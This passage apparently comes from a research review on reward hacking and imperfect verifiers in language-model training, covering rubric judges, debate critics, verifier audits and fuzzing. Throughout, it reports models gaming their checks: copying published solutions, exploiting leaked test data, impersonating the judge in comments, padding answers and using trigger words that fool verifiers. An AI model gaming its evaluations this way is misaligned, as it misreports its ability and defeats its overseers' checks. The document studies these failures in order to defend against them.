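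A low exploitation rate on one benchmark is weak evidence of a low rate on another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of these models on ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by ignoring the instructions. The models exploited 78% to 100% of those tasks, but at most 2% of the tasks on EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 had the highest exploitation rate on the planted files and the lowest on ImpossibleBench.

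### Shortcuts in the data

An agent can also find a shortcut without touching any file it shouldn't. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, gave seven agents three machine-learning tasks, each with an optional shortcut that improves the score on a public test set and fails on a hidden one. In the first task, the agent predicts a number $y$ for samples that come from some source, such as a device:

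$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

Here $x$ holds the measured features, $\beta$ holds weights that a model can learn, and $b_e$ is a fixed offset specific to device $e$. Suppose the features predict 10 and the device's offset is 3. A model that uses only the features predicts 10 and misses by 3. But the same devices appear in the training data and the public test set, so an agent can average a device's known values and predict 13. The hidden set contains only new devices, so the trick doesn't work there.

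Judge models classed 57.1% of all runs as reward hacking. The rate ranged from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often ran no experiments, to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Half the runs included an explicit rule against exploiting such leaks, which lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose. Before submitting, six of the seven agents described or questioned the shortcut in most of their runs that both judges classed as hacking.

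The figure without the rule probably overstates the problem. The agents were asked to get the lowest error on the public test set, and looking up the devices' offsets would be good modelling if the same devices were to appear again in practice. The 54.0% is stronger evidence, because those agents had been told that such shortcuts didn't count. In the third task, there was nothing to learn because the labels were coin flips, and the rate was only 16.3%.

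For selection, the agents' intentions matter less than what their scores predict. On the two numerical tasks, the median error of runs that the judges classed as hacking was about 1.0 higher on the hidden set than on the public one, compared with 0.01 for the other runs. The judges had seen the hidden scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their verdicts. A designer who chose by the public score would favour the runs classed as hacking.

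### The newest models

BAITBENCH tested models from early 2026, and later ones do not follow a simple trend. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, had judge models examine 3,810 runs that had passed their checks, and looked for evidence of deliberate exploitation. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation climbed steeply from one release to the next and then dropped:

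| Developer | Earlier model | Peak | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Part of the drop occurs because the rate counts only tasks the model passed. When a model stops exploiting a task it can't otherwise solve, it fails that task, which is then no longer counted. But on the 36 tasks that both Anthropic models passed, the rate fell from 67% to 11%. The bigger uncertainty is that the models did not all run under the same conditions, and some may have had easier access to the answers. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5 (3.0% against 1.5%), probably a difference of one task.

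The zero for GPT-6 Astra may not reflect a property of the model, because these rates depend on which exploits a benchmark leaves available. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) explicitly asked three frontier models to look for exploits and found them in 22% of 1,860 tasks. Luo and colleagues also found that blocking one recorded exploit could leave the same information accessible in another way, so they rerun the agents after each repair.

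A model that exploits a checker may still be able to do the task. One frontier model copied published solutions on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked the site with the solutions, the model still passed about two thirds of those tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on their repaired benchmark, with network access closed and clean grading. So a designer who discovers copying should rerun the policy under stricter conditions before rejecting it.

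### Do invariance checks close the gap?

Renaming the trains suggests a general defence. The designer lists changes that should not affect a correct answer, applies them, and rejects any result that stops working. In the controlled training run, this removed the shortcut almost completely.

But such a check rejects only results that depend on something the changes alter, and renaming doesn't alter colours. In the two-train example, "east if it has a red car" and "east if it has no blue car" both pass under any renaming, yet they disagree about a train whose only car is green. A disguised list can also pass. A model could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of colours, lengths and loads, and join the descriptions with "or". This answer would pass because it contains no names, but it would be useless for a train with a new combination. Helff and colleagues would have counted it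 as a real solution, and their figures can't show whether any model wrote one.

Swapping the colours as well wouldn't solve this, because the correct rule mentions red and would then fail. The designer has to understand the task well enough to know that colours matter and names don't. Testing on new, correctly labelled trains would expose many of the shortcuts that renaming misses, but only if the designer knows the correct rule or can look up the labels.

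A larger example is Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. It passed a suite of more than 900 test programs that engineers use to validate commercial compilers. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests but only 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted when it should have rejected them. Nobody had noticed this problem because the suite checked only valid programs.

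An invariance check would also have missed this. Renaming the variables in a test program would expose a table of stored outputs, but it only turns one valid program into another, so it never tests what happens with an invalid one. The designer would have to think of invalid programs first, and could then add them directly to the tests.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such checks as one-sided. A failure is good evidence that a result is wrong, while a pass means only that the result shows none of the faults someone thought to check for. A designer can therefore use invariance checks to reject policies, but should choose among the rest with a different kind of test.

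## Do stronger judges stop exploitation in open-ended tasks?

No program can test whether medical advice is good. For open-ended tasks like this, developers often train a language model on a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides which criteria a response meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

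Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge credits it and 0 if not. Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says when a fever needs urgent care | 5 | met | not met |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | not met | met |
| Explains how to take the temperature | 2 | not met | met |
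| Reward | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The responses earn the same reward, although only A tells the parent when to get help.

A policy can exploit this reward if the judge credits a response for criteria it doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. A stronger judge should make fewer grading errors, but it can't fill gaps in the rubric.

### Measuring what the training judge wrongly credits

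Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on medical and science questions. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the responses with the same rubrics. The panel was a held-out verifier because, unlike an ensemble used as a training reward, it only evaluated the policies.

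Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N J}{\sum w\,N}$$

$N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit. Suppose the training judge starts to credit the urgent-care criterion (weight 5) and the fluids criterion (weight 3). The response only tells the parent to watch the baby, so the panel unanimously rejects the urgent-care credit but not the fluids credit. The rate is then 5/8, or 62.5%.

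| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | stayed at 19–28% |

With the weak judge, the training reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward rose much less and levelled off. With the strong judge, the two rewards stayed close. Using larger policies did not prevent exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter models on the medical questions with the weak judge, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

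The panel is not fully independent of the training judges, because OpenAI made both of them and also made GPT-5.4, which is on the panel. If GPT-5.4 makes the same error as a training judge, the panel is not unanimous and the error goes uncounted, so this overlap makes the exploitation rate too low.

### How responses earn undeserved credit

The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types. One criterion in their rubrics requires a response to state that plasma volume grows more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The responses below are invented to show how a judge could wrongly credit it:

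| Type of failure | Share of cases | Response that the judge wrongly credits |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | "Plasma volume grows more than red cell mass." (No mention of dilution.) |
| Treats something implied as if the response had stated it | 34.6% | "A slightly low red cell count is normal in pregnancy." |
| Accepts a related but different point | 29.4% | "The heart pumps more blood during pregnancy." |

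The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one. Both judges made every type of error in nearly the same proportions, which barely changed during training.

### Choosing a checkpoint with a separate check

A rising exploitation rate does not prove that the policy is getting worse, because the rate also rises when honest improvements run out. The better evidence comes from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues tested the medical policies on 1,000 of its prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the grader:

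| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The HealthBench score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then declined. Mahmoud and colleagues say the policy lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give about 19%. The training reward didn't reveal the decline, since in every run it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint. A designer who used HealthBench as the held-out check would have chosen the step-200 checkpoint and avoided the loss. Training with the strong judge would have helped more, because its policy scored higher at step 200 than the weak judge's policy did at its best.

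Running three frontier models on every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also devised a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten responses to each question.
2. Calculate how probable the policy finds those responses with the rubric in its prompt, as an average log-probability per token.
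3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same responses.
4. Subtract the average with the rubric from the average without it.

If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see it. Matching those answers is a useful target because the policy does far better when it can see the rubric. On the medical questions, the untrained model got 0.75 from the panel when it could see the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 0.38 without it.

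In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in panel reward. In the weak-judge medical runs with three model sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward (out of 100), while stopping at the training reward's peak lost 0.45 to 1.81. Stopping at the gap's peak therefore gave nearly the best checkpoint, though even a bad choice would have lost little in these runs.

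The gap depends on the rubric, so it can't reveal what the rubric omits. In both runs with strong judges, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges who did not use the rubric preferred the original model.

### A strong judge with an incomplete rubric

That preference is the study's second main finding. Mahmoud and colleagues took the last medical checkpoint trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its responses with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same three models preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated both models from 1 to 7:

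| Quality, judged without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than every way it could mislead. During training, responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. The policy met more of the criteria about what to include, but slightly fewer of those about what to avoid. Longer answers also contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and they did not test whether changing the weights would help.

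The overall rating fell less with a stronger training judge. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. But if the ratings without the rubric are closer to what users want, a designer who gives the strongest available judge this rubric will still select the wrong policy, and more accurate grading would only make the designer more confident in that choice.

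### How much to trust the panel

The comparison without a rubric somewhat favoured the original model. The judges' instructions told them to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which may be good guidance for medical advice. The result was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts. The trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points there, and a majority of the panel preferred the original on 57% of the prompts where both kinds of judging produced a winner.

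The researchers also checked the panel's grading against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each domain. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and fails (100 is perfect). The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, about the same as the panel. So when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge credited, it's not clear which is wrong, and the strong judge's exploitation rate of 15–28% may partly be disagreement between similarly accurate graders. The steep rise in the weak judge's exploitation rate in medicine is harder to explain this way.

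Three judges may provide fewer than three independent opinions. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which nine frontier judges made such correlated errors that together they were equivalent to about two independent votes. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and used policies from only one model family, Qwen2.5.

### Is the rubric incomplete, or is adding up the problem?

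*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduced the reversal in medicine with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, but explains it differently. When the reward is a weighted sum, a policy can miss the decision that matters and make up the points with easy additions, as Response B does in the fever example. After training, the model's answer to "My baby has a fever" was 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

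The researchers kept the criteria word for word but sorted them into groups. The policy earned a group's weight only if it met every criterion in it. If all three fever criteria formed one group, Responses A and B would both earn 0. The researchers then measured coverage (the HealthBench score under criteria written for each example) and appropriateness (the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on). Training used neither set of criteria.

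| Medical policy | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same, with the response limit halved | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained on the same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Full method, with rewritten groups | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the criteria are added up matters. But most of the loss remained even with the full method, in which certain failures, such as delaying urgent care, also cancel a group's credit. An incomplete rubric could account for much of the remaining loss. Grouping also requires the judge to enforce every part of a compound requirement, but the most common specific error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was crediting a response that met only one part.

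Fine-tuning the model to imitate example responses from the same rubric dataset, a simpler method that uses no reinforcement learning, did better on appropriateness, raising it to 66.3, and gave about the same HealthBench coverage as the full method. But it lowered accuracy on a medical exam from 65.2% to 59.5%. A designer should therefore include a policy like this in the comparison, rather than only policies trained on different rubric rewards.

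The same experiments give a reason to distrust judging without a rubric. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of comparisons and another preferred it in 90.3%, so a designer using either judge alone would have seen a decisive result.

### When exploitation starts, and who notices

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a judge to make exploitation easier to study. They added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself, and tracked the rubric score and the bonus separately. The policy exploited the bias in six of eight settings, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. Exploitation began later when the favoured feature rarely appeared in good answers, taking more than 450 steps for self-praise on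 both datasets. A 60-step trial would have missed all six cases, so a judge that looks safe in a short run may still be exploited in a longer one.

They also built an agent that searches the training logs for the point where exploitation begins. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the planted bias. Its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point in five of the six runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Moya and colleagues proved that the logs alone can't reveal accepted errors, but the agent also uses outside knowledge of what a suspicious answer looks like.

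Some exploits are easy to recognise on inspection. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), policies increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these responses high scores. The researchers then had the judge quote the text supporting each credit, and removed the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs defects in the rubric before training.

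Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, instead varied the reward by ignoring a random part of each rubric at every training step. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked the policies on other benchmarks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much. In their largest science run, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric, and by 16.4 points when about half of the criteria were dropped. The peak scores were closer, at 67.5 and 69.8. The method is most useful when checking every checkpoint with the stronger judge is too expensive, because a designer who can do that can simply stop training at the peak.

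A stronger judge can be fooled too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary training judges with judges that reason before they grade, and scored the resulting policies with a still stronger "gold-standard" judge. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high scores from the gold-standard judge, but *Checking the Checkers* reports that they had learned to write answers that fooled it too, and that they reached an 89.6% win rate on a public creative-writing benchmark. Using that judge to select a policy would have favoured the exploit.

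### Training a critic to help the judge

Debate training gives the judge an opponent's arguments instead of replacing it with a stronger model. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested it on mathematics problems, where they could measure exploitation exactly. The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. Each round works as follows:

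1. The policy, acting as generator, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, writes a short argument against it.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest. With six votes out of eight, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its solutions did this after 30% of training, and nearly all did after 60%. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could tell correct answers from wrong ones for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

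| Training reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Check against the correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Without an answer key, the designer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, but the choice of checkpoint matters less if accuracy stays near its peak.

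Debate can also help a much weaker judge. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and limited it to fewer than 50 words, adding a rebuttal by the generator raised accuracy almost to that of the standard judge with a critic. However, the arguments were often bad, with the critic inventing quotations and the generator answering in bold and capital letters.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every prompt, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even in the main experiment, the critic learned to quibble with correct solutions, despite instructions to confirm them. A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues, which also trained on mathematics, found that debate raised accuracy but made exploitation worse. Kenton and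 colleagues attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that study, most of which its policy could already solve before training.

Debate training is slower, and these results measure only whether the final answer was right. In mathematics, the judge can sometimes settle a dispute by working out the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues have not yet tested debate on tasks with no objective answer, where they expect a judge to find it much harder to separate sound arguments from merely persuasive ones.

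## Can a verifier's weaknesses be measured before training?

In most experiments so far, researchers found a verifier's weaknesses by training a policy and seeing what it exploited. Testing the verifier before training takes much less compute. In this test, which researchers call an audit, the designer prepares results of known quality, scores them with the verifier, and checks whether the scores match.

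### Selection error and signed gap

An audit can measure how often a verifier ranks results wrongly. The verifier's selection error is the probability that it scores the worse of two results higher, when the two differ in true quality. A tie counts as half an error. Suppose the designer prepares ten pairs, and the verifier scores the better result higher in seven, the worse one higher in two, and the two equal in one. The selection error is then (2 + 0.5)/10 = 0.25. A verifier that ranks every pair correctly has a selection error of 0, and one that picks at random has 0.5.

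An audit can also measure whether the verifier overrates or underrates results. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true score, so a positive gap means the verifier overrates results on average.

A large signed gap can be harmless. A verifier that adds 0.2 to every score has a signed gap of 0.2 but a selection error of 0, so the designer would still choose the right policy. GRPO training wouldn't change either, because GRPO compares each response only with the others in its group.

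The hard part is knowing the true quality. On most tasks the designer has to estimate it with another imperfect check.

### A task with computable truth

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by building a task where a program can compute the true quality of an answer. A language model must explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action, such as sending an email. The policy is an ordered list of rules about ten features, including the user's role, the target domain and whether the message contains passwords. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to check them all.

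A set of facts is a sufficient reason for a decision if no change to the other features could alter the decision. It is minimal if every fact in it is needed. The true score of an explanation combines precision $P$, the share of cited facts that belong to a minimal reason, with recall $R$, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In one example from the experiment, three facts settled the decision, but the explanation cited those three and five irrelevant ones. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, so it scored 0.55. (The full score also subtracts penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.)

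Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven flawed versions of this exact verifier and audited each one. For 60 contexts, they wrote six kinds of explanations, including faithful ones, ones that cited every feature, and ones that cited only irrelevant features. They also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each verifier for 150 steps and scored every response with the exact verifier, without using those scores in training.

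The model's true score on policies it had not trained on was 0.731 at the start. The last column below shows the score after training, with two values where the researchers ran two random seeds:

| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency: checks whether the cited facts settle the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
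| Recall only: ignores irrelevant facts | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only: checks just the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Noise: misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse: can't tell related facts apart | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Stale: lacks one of the policy's rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
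| Language model as judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Padding, saturation, dilution and harmless errors

The sufficiency verifier taught the model to pad its explanations, because citing nearly every feature always settles the decision. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on held-out policies while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. By the end of training, explanations cited an average of 7.5 facts in one run and 8.6 in the other, compared with fewer than four under the exact verifier. The explanations also got slightly shorter, so a monitor that flagged long answers would have missed the padding. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness and a similar gap between its score and the true score (0.974 against 0.692).

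The outcome-only verifier caused saturation. Almost every response stated the right decision, so the responses in a group usually earned the same reward and the model had nothing to learn from. This happened in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier gave a perfect score throughout, while the true score gradually fell to 0.714.

Noise weakened the training signal. At 5% it did little harm, but at 15% and 30% the model ended below its starting score. With ten features, a 15% noise rate leaves only $0.85^{10}$, or about 20%, of explanations with no misread feature.

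The other errors were mostly harmless because they preserved the ranking of explanations. At the end of one run, the stale verifier's training score was only 0.619, although the model's true score was 0.875. The audit had found little error in the language-model judge's rankings, and the trained model's final score matched the exact verifier's average. Arunkumar and colleagues had informally expected the model to exploit this judge because the judge overrated explanations at the start of training.

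Noise of 15% lowered the final true score about as much as padding did. But the noisy verifier's scores were low, which would be a sign to the designer that something was wrong, while the sufficiency verifier's scores were excellent.

### Does the audit predict the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised their runs in one relation:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

Damage is the average final score under the exact verifier (0.871) minus the run's final true score. $s$ is the selection error, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards within the group differ, which lets the model learn from those steps. A designer can estimate $u$ from a short pilot run. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones.

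In the first sufficiency run, $s$ was 0.209 and $u$ was 0.547. The relation gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, and the actual damage was 0.204. The relation was less accurate for the outcome-only run, giving 0.071 when the damage was 0.158. The researchers fitted both constants to these same runs, so these results are not yet predictions.

Optimism may also explain less of the difference between the two constants than it seems to. All the pessimistic verifiers that did much harm were noisy, while the harmful optimistic ones had consistent blind spots. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of underrating from that of random error, which weakens the researchers' advice to make a verifier pessimistic when in doubt.

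They then repeated the experiment in different software, with two models and several training set-ups. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten new runs, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. It also did more damage than the stale verifier in every configuration. The optimistic constant was again larger, at 0.565 against 0.175.

The size of the damage did not replicate. It averaged 0.218 in the original sufficiency runs but ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. In the first new run, the relation predicted 0.311 and the researchers observed 0.084. They tested differences in numerical precision and in the number of trained parameters, but neither explained the gap. The audit can therefore help a designer rank verifiers by risk, but it can't predict how much a given verifier will reduce performance.

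The damage also depended on the policy's starting skill. It was 0.017, indistinguishable from zero, with a weakly prepared Phi model, and 0.087 after longer preparation of the same model. A verifier that seems safe with a weak policy may therefore fail with a better one.

The researchers also tried 14 real access policies. The audit gave similar results, but the task was too easy for training to show clear damage. The model that had learned to pad its citations on the artificial policies kept doing so on the real ones, and it got the highest average score of the six models tested (0.779), ahead of the two trained with the exact verifier (0.740 and 0.745). Real decisions often depend on one or two facts, and on these policies citing almost everything raised recall more than it lowered precision. The differences in average score are within the margin of error, but a designer who chose by that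 score alone would have picked the model that pads. Looking at precision and recall separately would have revealed the padding.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems with three tests each, and randomly reversed some of the test results. With up to 20% noise, the final score was within one point of training without noise, and with 30% it was about two points lower. At 20%, the margin of error runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the revised paper doesn't claim a general threshold. Other papers still often cite it for the claim that training tolerates 15% noise, and some researchers have concluded that verifier errors hardly matter.

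In these runs, the noise reversed all the test results for a whole group of responses at once. That is an unusually mild kind of error for GRPO. Reversing every result in a group turns each response's score $A$ into $-A$, so if this happens with probability $p$, the average score is

$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A.$$

With 30% noise, the average update still points in the right direction but is 0.4 times as strong. Plesner and colleagues found that 10% noise lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.854 when they reversed each test result independently, but only to 0.891 when the noise applied to whole groups.

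Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) reached a much less comforting conclusion in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using verifiers with specific flaws built in. One accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", and another accepted any response containing "python".

In *Checking the Checkers*, the model trained with the "Certainly" flaw learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but it stopped improving once nearly every response earned the reward. Its accuracy ended at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier was accurate. When trained with the "python" flaw, the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented output and stopped doing the arithmetic, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

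The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, Egashira and colleagues had the verifier accept answers that were nearly right. Training plateaued when the verifier accepted near misses on both sides of the correct number, but it could collapse with a lopsided version, even though that version accepted fewer wrong answers.

### Why random and systematic errors differ

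The two results are compatible because a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 15% of wrong answers and rejects 15% of right ones. Right answers earn 0.85 on average and wrong ones earn 0.15, and the only way for the policy to earn more is to be right more often. *Checking the Checkers* expresses this with a quantity called the Youden index,

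$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

where $\rho^+$ is the rate of accepted errors and $\rho^-$ the rate at which the verifier rejects correct answers. Here $J$ is 0.7. Theory predicts that training moves in the right direction if $J$ is positive, goes nowhere if it is 0, and makes the policy worse if it is negative.

Suppose another verifier makes no random errors but accepts any response containing a certain word, which appears in 1% of responses. An audit would find it far more accurate than the first verifier. But it always rewards responses with that word, so training can make the word more common until every response contains it, and the verifier then accepts all wrong answers.

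Some systematic errors are less dangerous than this. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier rejected correct answers in a particular format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate verifier.

*Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies and concludes that they appear to conflict mostly because they tested different kinds of error. Even random errors can be harmful. In one study the review cites, a Qwen model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when none were reversed, but a Llama model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

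It's also unclear which kind of random error is worse. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on grade-school mathematics, in which rejecting correct answers did more harm than accepting wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment on programming that found the opposite. With $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 14.6 when most of the verifier's errors were accepting wrong answers and 16.0 when most were rejecting correct ones. The difference between the experiments may come from how often the models were right. Even without noise, the programming model scored only 20.8, so most of its responses were wrong and the verifier had more chances to accept wrong answers. A model that is usually right would give the verifier more chances to reject correct ones.

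Real verifiers usually make both kinds of error. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with language models that predicted the test results, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the judges differed in both the rate and the type of their errors, so it isn't clear which difference affected the scores.

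### Fuzzing a verifier

Auditing a verifier requires wrong results to test it on. Designers can get them by systematically altering answers, which software testers call fuzzing. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* applies this to verifiers for mathematics, programming and tool calls (structured commands that a model sends to other software). Each altered answer goes to the verifier under test and to a stricter one. If only the verifier under test accepts the answer, it probably has a bug.

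The paper also shows which fixes matter most. A deliberately careless tool-call verifier accepted 437 of 500 wrong calls:

| Check added | Wrong calls still accepted, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| None beyond the required fields | 437 |
| Correct tool name | 374 |
| Correct argument values | 187 |
| No extra fields | 124 |
| No duplicate fields | 62 |
| Nothing outside the call itself | 0 |

The final zero applies only to the calls that the fuzzer generated. A zero can also be meaningless. The existing validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test didn't show whether it would accept a well-formed call with the wrong values. A designer should record how many of the prepared results the verifier could evaluate.

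Verifiers sometimes disagree because they define a correct answer differently, not because of a coding error. Math-verify, a widely used answer checker, accepted 10 of 60 answers that the stricter verifier counted as wrong. All ten mentioned the correct number but didn't mark it as the final answer. Accepting them is a bug only if the designer required the final answer to be marked.

These tests involved no language-model training. A simple search over prepared answers found an exploit within four attempts in every mathematics and tool-call trial, but many of those answers were already exploits, and a real policy would first have to produce one.

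### Leaky tests that did little harm

Sampling from the untrained policy shows which errors it is already likely to make. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used this method on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with about three tests each. For every problem, the researchers sampled 16 programs from the untrained model, then ran the ones that passed the original tests on a much larger set. If three of ten passing programs fail the larger set, the problem's leakiness is 0.3.

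They then trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with the original tests as the reward and another with the larger set, running each version five times for 400 steps. They had registered the main comparison in advance, including how large a difference they would count as harmful.

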